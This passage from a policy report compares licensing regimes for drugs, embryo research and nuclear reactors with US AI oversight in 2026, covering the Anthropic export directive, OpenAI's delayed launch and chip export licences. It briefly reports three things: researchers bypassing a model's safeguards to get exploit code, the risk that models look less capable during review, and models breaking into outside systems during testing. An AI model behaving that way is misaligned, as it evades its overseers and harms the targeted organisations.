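Within a decade the law had influential critics. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 afterwards. The fall had begun before the law passed, and the number also fell in other countries, so the efficacy rule can't explain all of it. Doctors also complained that useful medicines were reaching British patients years before American patients. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Consumer groups had supported strict review in 1962, but now some of the patients with the most at stake were on the same side as the drug companies.

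Neither group wanted to end drug approval, because patients wanted medicines that worked and companies benefited from doctors' trust in approved drugs. Both wanted faster decisions, and the FDA wanted more staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to use them to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. By 1997 it was to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. Refusals counted as decisions, so the targets did not require the agency to approve more drugs.

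Companies were willing to pay because earlier approval could be worth more than the fee. Suppose a new drug will earn $300 million a year until its patent expires. Because the patent expires on the same date whenever sales begin, each month spent waiting for approval costs the company about $25 million. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and had passed $4 million by 2025. The company would recover even a $4 million fee if paying it brought approval forward by five days.

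Reviews got faster. The GAO found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The fees helped mainly by paying for more reviewers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that extra reviewers shortened reviews whether fees or taxes paid their salaries. Patients may have gained less time than these figures suggest. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim found in 2020 that getting from permission to begin human trials to approval still took about eight years, as it had in the 1980s.

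The FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies expires every five years, but the ban on selling unapproved drugs is permanent. This is close to the design in which the Fireworks Board's power to issue licences expires and dealers lobby to renew it. If Congress let the fees lapse, companies would still need approval but the FDA would have far fewer people to grant it, so companies have a strong interest in keeping the FDA well funded. Congress has renewed the fees every time, although in 2022 it did so on the last day. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a set level, which stops Congress from simply replacing tax money with fees.

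Critics object that this arrangement makes the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human medicines, and it negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. Until 2002, the early agreements also kept the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs for harm after they went on sale, a task that matters to patients but doesn't help a company get approval.

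The evidence that fees have made medicines less safe is mixed. The GAO found that 3.5% of the drugs the FDA approved after the law were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% of those approved before it, a difference small enough to be chance. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers corrected it and still found the pattern. If they are right, the deadline caused the problems, and a fully tax-funded agency with the same deadline might make the same mistakes.

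Companies also have to supply less evidence than they once did. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim found that about 81% of new drugs approved in the mid-1990s had at least two main trials supporting them, compared with about 53% two decades later. More of the recent drugs treat cancer or rare diseases, for which a second large trial can be slow or impossible. Fees gave the industry a regular part in negotiations, but Congress and patient groups had also pressed for more flexibility.

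The current fees run until 30 September 2027. The FDA held its first public meeting on the next renewal in July 2025 and must send Congress the package it negotiates with industry by 15 January 2027. Congress will then have about eight months to pass it. Fees don't stop an agency's political leaders from dismissing its staff. In the spring of 2025, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare drug reviewers.

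### Embryo research in Britain

British scientists wanted a licensing law because they feared a ban. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that research on human embryos should require a licence and stop 14 days after fertilisation. A bill to ban this research won its first major vote in the House of Commons in 1985 by 238 votes to 66, and failed only because opponents used up the time for debate.

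Medical organisations set up a voluntary licensing body that year, while scientists and patients began to campaign for embryo research, telling legislators that it could help infertile couples and prevent inherited disease. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid such diseases. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and created an authority, the HFEA, to issue licences and inspect clinics.

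The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, showed that scientists might be able to make a human embryo without it. An anti-abortion group argued in court that such embryos fell outside the law, and in 2001 a judge agreed. Parliament then quickly banned reproductive cloning. The country's highest court eventually ruled that the Act did cover cloned embryos, but the Act's supporters could not count on judges to interpret every outdated definition so broadly.

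The coalition had also changed by then. Fertility treatment had become routine, and some doctors who provided it resented the HFEA's paperwork. Charities for people with Parkinson's and other diseases had become more prominent because they hoped for treatments from embryonic stem cells. When the government proposed in 2006 to forbid most research on embryos that combined human and animal material, scientists and these charities persuaded it to allow such research under licence. Opponents tried to restore the ban in 2008 and lost by 336 votes to 176.

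The 2008 Act widened the definition of an embryo, so that the licence requirement applied regardless of how an embryo was made. It also gave clear legal recognition to same-sex couples as parents. Parliament kept the HFEA, the criminal penalties and the 14-day limit. Ministers had wanted to merge the HFEA with the regulator of human tissue, but dropped the plan after a parliamentary committee objected.

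A more serious threat came in July 2010, when a new coalition government proposed to abolish the HFEA and divide its work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, and a new research agency. Clinics and scientists would still have needed licences. The government wanted to reduce the number of public bodies, simplify administration and save money, and did not object to embryo research.

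Members of the House of Lords led the resistance, among them Warnock and Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA. They argued that the HFEA had expertise that a general inspector would lack, and that the public accepted controversial research because a specialist body supervised it. Their case became stronger in 2011, when a television documentary exposed the abuse of patients at a private hospital that the Care Quality Commission was supposed to oversee. In March 2012, a House of Commons committee warned that the commission was in no position to take on the HFEA's work.

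Most people who answered a government consultation in 2012 also opposed the transfer. The government dropped the plan in January 2013 and ordered a review of how the HFEA could run more efficiently. Ministers had enough votes to abolish the authority, but the likely savings were small, and the fight would have taken time from higher priorities. The plan was a weaker challenge than a campaign to end licensing, so the HFEA's survival doesn't show that it could withstand such a campaign.

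Scientists had a further reason to defend the authority, because the licence still protected them. A British scientist with an HFEA licence can tell critics that an official body has examined and approved the project. The United States has no national licence for embryo research, and every year since 1996 Congress has forbidden federal funding for research that destroys embryos. But scientists also want to change the terms, and in November 2024 the HFEA itself recommended doubling the limit to 28 days, which would need a new law. Any such bill would give opponents a chance to propose restrictions, as they did in 2008.

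### A test for preserving and emptying reforms

The best way to judge a reform is to take applications that the old regime was right to refuse and check whether the new rules would still stop them. Suppose the Fireworks Board refused 20 applications over five years, and fire engineers independent of the Board and the dealers later judge that 15 of the refusals prevented a real danger and five were needless. A reform that would still stop 14 of the 15 and let the other five through has preserved the regime and improved it. If it would stop only three of the 15, it has removed most of the regime's protection, even if every dealer still holds a certificate.

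This is more informative than counting approvals. In trucking, a rising approval rate showed that the licence no longer kept many companies out. But an agency may also approve nearly every application because it tells applicants early what to fix, and weak applicants withdraw.

Rules can be strict on paper when nobody has time to apply them, so past refusals aren't enough to show that a regime is still strict. Suppose a board has 20 reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year, and it receives 30 applications. Each application gets 1,000 hours. If the board loses five reviewers and applications double, each gets 375 hours. The standard hasn't changed, but reviewers will miss faults that they used to find. It then matters a great deal whether a company can start selling when the time for review runs out. Under the 1938 drug law it could, but since 1962 it has had to wait.

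People must also be unable to do the same thing without the licence. A test reactor that the Department of Energy approves isn't a way round the NRC as long as it stays a test, but it would be if the company could sell its electricity to the public with only the department's approval.

The FDA would still stop thalidomide, so the 1992 law passes the test on safety. Efficacy is harder to judge, because the agency now approves some drugs on evidence it might once have considered too weak. In Britain, keeping a human embryo in the lab for 15 days was illegal in 1991 and still is.

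In January 2022 the NRC refused an application from the nuclear start-up Oklo because it lacked information about possible accidents and the reactor's safety systems. Oklo has since started up a test reactor under the Department of Energy's programme. Under the October 2026 rule, the NRC could still refuse an application with the same gaps. Whether it would depends on the rules due in 2027 and on how many experienced reviewers are left to notice what is missing. Some critics of the NRC think the 2022 refusal was too strict. Their objection shows a weakness in the test, because the two sides have to agree on which of the old refusals were right, and that agreement is much easier to get before anyone has proposed a reform.

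## Licensing of advanced AI as it stands in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, American companies did not need a general licence to train or release an AI model. But for 18 days in June, the Commerce Department controlled who could use two of Anthropic's models by making the company apply for export licences. OpenAI also held back a public launch that month at the government's request. Both happened under President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office.

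### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework for licensing AI that September. It would have required companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test their models before release, manage the risks and report harmful incidents.

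*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made a more detailed proposal. Governments would set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on their work, and give a regulator enforcement powers, which might include licensing. The paper considered licences both for releasing a model and for developing one.

A licence for release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, or one that someone steals before launch. A licence for training would cover both, but officials would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do. They could consider only the planned amount of computation and the company's security and record.

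Congress enacted none of these proposals, and some of the support for them faded. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### Two reversals without a vote in Congress

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much weaker than a licensing regime. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department and share their safety test results, but the department had no power to refuse permission. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. In June 2026, Trump signed his own AI security order. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

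Biden's last AI measure, a January 2025 Commerce Department rule usually called the AI diffusion rule, extended export licensing for advanced chips to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the worldwide licensing rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the administration's approach as a policy of non-enforcement. The department had made the rule ineffective by announcing that it would not apply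 it, but older licence requirements for selling advanced chips to China remained.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models, but Trump postponed the signing in May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies for up to 30 days' access to their models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

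Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will use the model before everyone else.

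In the text, the 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give partners access on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the government could see the model from 2 August, about 60 days before the public did.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. It also warns that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

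The disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. The order's general provisions preserve any authority that agencies already have under other laws, so the government could still demand a licence where an existing statute allowed it. It made such a demand ten days later.

### Two models that needed a licence

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

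The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an Anthropic post from 30 June, adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans lost access even though the licence requirement did not apply to them.

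Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had restricted access for foreign nationals everywhere.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first was the 2018 export control law, which ended the long lapse in export legislation and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

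Both grounds depended on new readings of the rules. Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, although the 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power, though legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

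Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted, and who would decide. An ordinary licensing law would specify the requirements and who decides before anyone applied.

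An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the department's statutory authority. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. The restrictions ended before the courts decided whether Commerce's new interpretations were correct.

### How the controls ended

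On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. In a letter cited by DW, he attributed the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks.

The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often.

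Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was small, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. If other models could do the same things, restricting only Anthropic's did little for security. But the department may have worried about what else users could get from Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards, and tests of the reported flaws would not resolve that concern.

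The controls continued to affect Anthropic's behaviour after they ended. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, dedicated staff and substantial computing power for testing. Some of these commitments built on existing arrangements. The department gave up the licence requirement, though it could send another letter to reimpose it, and gained a closer role in future releases.

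### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its three GPT-5.6 models, but when it announced them on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that officials had asked for the limited preview and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company had agreed because it thought cooperation was the best way to reach a wider release soon.

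The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then, OpenAI had waited 12 days since the preview began.

No public order or statute required OpenAI to wait. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI made it while a competitor's models were offline, and could reasonably expect trouble if it refused. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

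### A framework nobody outside could read

Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review process. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was ready but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. They had apparently not seen the final details when the White House invited companies to a meeting on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

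It is sensible for the government to keep the exact tests secret, because developers or foreign governments that saw them might train models to look less capable during a review. But it could still explain how it handles applications, who makes the decision and what a company can do if it disagrees.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. It also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

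The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several things that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered. A developer outside the process would find it hard to plan without knowing whether the framework covered its models.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI.

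The task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for the main promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
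| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The internal controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", but nobody had fully defined these by the time of the meeting, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor. The companies had less than a month to hire auditors, whose work still lacked a clear scope.

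The accord does not require companies to hold a licence. Each company hires its own auditor, and its own board reviews its compliance. In the fireworks case, this would be like every dealer promising to employ an inspector, with no official able to close a warehouse when the inspector found a fault. The accord does go further than a pre-release review in one respect, because internal controls can apply to a model that a company is still testing. Companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, too early for a review of finished products to have helped.

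### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June letter, the OpenAI delay and the secret framework together amount to a licensing regime, because the government sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. It also argues that the treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused a request.

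The administration describes the process as voluntary cooperation. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration's statements contrast Biden's approach with its own work "hand-in-hand with American industry". Officials can point out that the order contains no penalty for staying out, that the leading companies helped shape the framework, and that Commerce withdrew the controls on Anthropic within three weeks.

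The three episodes support the think tank's argument to different degrees. For 18 days, Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement, not just a de facto one, and the government backed it with penalties. Its lawfulness is disputed. The requirement covered two models and applied only to foreign users, but in practice it stopped everyone from using them.

OpenAI's case fits the idea of de facto licensing better. The company had a product ready, asked officials what they wanted and waited for approval that no law required. But this is only one case, and a company might agree to a short delay for its own reasons, such as staying on good terms with a large customer. The argument would be stronger if companies routinely waited for clearance, or if officials had clearly refused it to one. Since the framework and its reviews are secret, outsiders can't tell how often either has happened.

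The think tank also says the government punishes companies that don't comply. Anthropic is a poor example of this, because it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. This suggests that cooperation did not protect a company from controls. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. There is too little published evidence to confirm or rule that out.

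An AI developer in late 2026 faces an unpublished threshold, several agencies with overlapping roles and no public standard for approval. A dealer under the Fireworks Act, by contrast, knows that the threshold is 50 kilograms, that the Board decides and that the nearest house must be 100 metres away. The AI arrangement makes it easier for officials to respond to a new danger, but also to favour one company over another without anyone noticing.

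Both companies have asked for a more predictable process. OpenAI wants one that is repeatable for future releases. Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The companies' interests differ from the public's, since a company may support a clear process mainly because it expects to pass. But a public process would also make refusals easier to defend.

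### The testing centre

The US government's main civilian body for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025. It evaluates models under agreements with companies but can't refuse permission for a release.

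Its budget has been small. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed the department to spend up to $10 million on it, while Britain had set aside £100 million to launch its own AI safety body. If a technical expert costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 experts to test models from several large companies, each of which employs far more researchers.

The 2026 order gave agencies more to do but relied on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear how much money and staff agencies would have for the technical work, including the tests that decide which models are covered. Help from companies can fill part of the gap, and Anthropic's June commitments included computing power for government testing. Anthropic could withdraw that help, however, whereas drug companies pay for reviews of their products through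 fees that Congress sets in law.

The centre also lacks the independence of a board with fixed terms. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and no statute protects her successors. The director works under the commerce secretary, who in June 2026 was deciding whether to keep the controls on Anthropic's models while the centre's researchers tested the company's safeguards.

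According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, they were willing to reach a finding that did not obviously support the secretary's order. But the public learned of the finding from the company that benefited from it. If a centre published its own results on a schedule fixed in advance, it would be harder for the secretary or a company to use them selectively.

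The centre may matter less than its news coverage suggests, because under the June order the NSA director decides which models are covered, in consultation with other officials. The NSA has expertise in computer attacks that a small standards body would struggle to match. It is also part of the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when the order gave the NSA this role.

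### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace or limit these arrangements, but most would make companies test, report or publish without giving anyone the power to refuse permission. The Senate proposal closest to a licence is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Power to refuse permission before release |
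|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Developers take part in an Energy Department testing programme | Limited: a developer that does not take part may not release its model |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Developers report safety incidents, and federal law overrides state AI laws | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | More incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits where AI helps to build new models | None reported |
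| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency restriction of a model, as its title suggests | Uncertain: a kill switch normally acts on a system already running |

The Senate bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules. A developer that took part in the bill's testing programme could apparently release its model even if the test results were poor, so the programme is closer to compulsory testing than to a full licence. Officials would then recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

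Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, began the FRONTIER Act as a joint bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could then add their own safety rules, which companies have opposed because they would have to follow different rules in different states.

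An earlier preemption clause would have overridden state laws for three years. State laws would then have applied again unless the companies secured enough votes to renew the clause.

Other proposals came earlier in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would set out ways to assess frontier models and test their security, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its summary does not mention a licence. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the restriction.

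None of these measures had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, and several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies.

### Chip exports show how a licence can change

Export licences for AI chips are older and better established than any control on models. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. The 2018 export control law leaves the details to the Commerce Department, so each administration can decide which chips need a licence and how readily to grant one.

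Under Biden, the department normally refused license applications. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the license requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, but within months it agreed to allow sales. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it also agreed to let the company sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

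Nvidia still had to apply for licences, but by 11 May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records released by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported by Lau and colleagues. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The sellers had delivered none of these chips by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending H200s to China, so the approvals show how far the policy had loosened but don't measure how much computing power China gained.

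Support for stricter licensing grew again in November. Newspapers reported that the Commerce Department had approved buyers with links to blacklisted companies or military suppliers, and that a foreign intelligence agency might have targeted Huang. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later, it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

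Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. According to The New York Times, the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The licence requirement did little to stop Megaspeed from remaining a major customer during this time.

Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding restrictions, but at the start of December legislators were still circulating different versions of the text.

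A permanent ban would take the decision away from the department. A president who wanted to sell the chips would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas now he can change the licensing policy. The department could also no longer approve low-risk sales, such as one to a hospital. Legislators usually give up that flexibility only if they distrust the officials who would use it, as many did by November.

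### Europe's delay and China's filings

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not generally require official permission to release a model. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must check that their products meet the rules before selling them. They can do most of these checks themselves, though some products need approval from an independent body.

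Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. An amending law postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The National Law Review reported that it had entered into force on 27 July. Supporters of a delay had to win a vote because the original law had fixed the date, whereas the US commerce secretary could suspend the AI diffusion rule with an announcement.

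China has a stricter system, which is called filing but in practice works as licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if those services can influence public opinion. Officials test the service and can withhold approval.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024. Official guidance tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other material the state forbids. A model could pass and still be able to find dangerous software flaws, the ability that led the United States to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

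## What would make AI licensing last or fail

The United States has no AI licensing law yet, so the prospects for one depend first on who would vote for it and who would defend it later. As of December 2026, many groups want stricter AI rules, but few have asked for licensing, and the companies that would need licences disagree about it.

### A coalition that agrees on little

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two networks that fought over AI in the midterm elections. Public First, which gets money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million seeking lighter rules. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million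 backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says a key dispute between such groups is whether federal law should override state AI laws. That dispute would remain even if the groups all agreed on a licence.

Employees and investors have already limited what one side can spend. In June Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Leading the Future still plans to spend in 2028.

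Companies that publish their models' weights have the most reason to oppose a licence. A company that sells access to a model can switch it off if it loses its licence, as Anthropic did in June. Once weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, so officials can't undo the release and would have to be more cautious about open models from the start.

Many states have gone further than Congress. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that state legislators returned with narrower bills after governors stopped broader ones. Connecticut's governor signed a wide-ranging AI law despite a veto request from CCIA, a technology trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado moved the other way, rewriting its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy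 group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

Republicans are divided over AI safety legislation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, was "unfixable", and the bill died. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen U.S. House members, co-chaired by two Democrats and one Republican.

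Democrats mostly want more regulation but differ on how much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Jimmy Panetta, whom Leading the Future supported, emphasises innovation and competitiveness. People holding either position could support some AI law together, but probably not the same licensing scheme.

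### What voters wanted in November

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the party ended long Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who took a hard line on data centres.

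Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests on data centres and similar developments. They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review requirement.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Both results can be right if the polls asked different questions, since a voter might count AI among five major factors but choose the cost of living when allowed only one. If so, AI could help decide a close race, but voters may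 not punish a legislator who lets an AI bill die and does well on prices.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for licensing. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. People may lose interest in AI policy once their town has banned data centres or their electricity has become cheaper. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data-centre costs.

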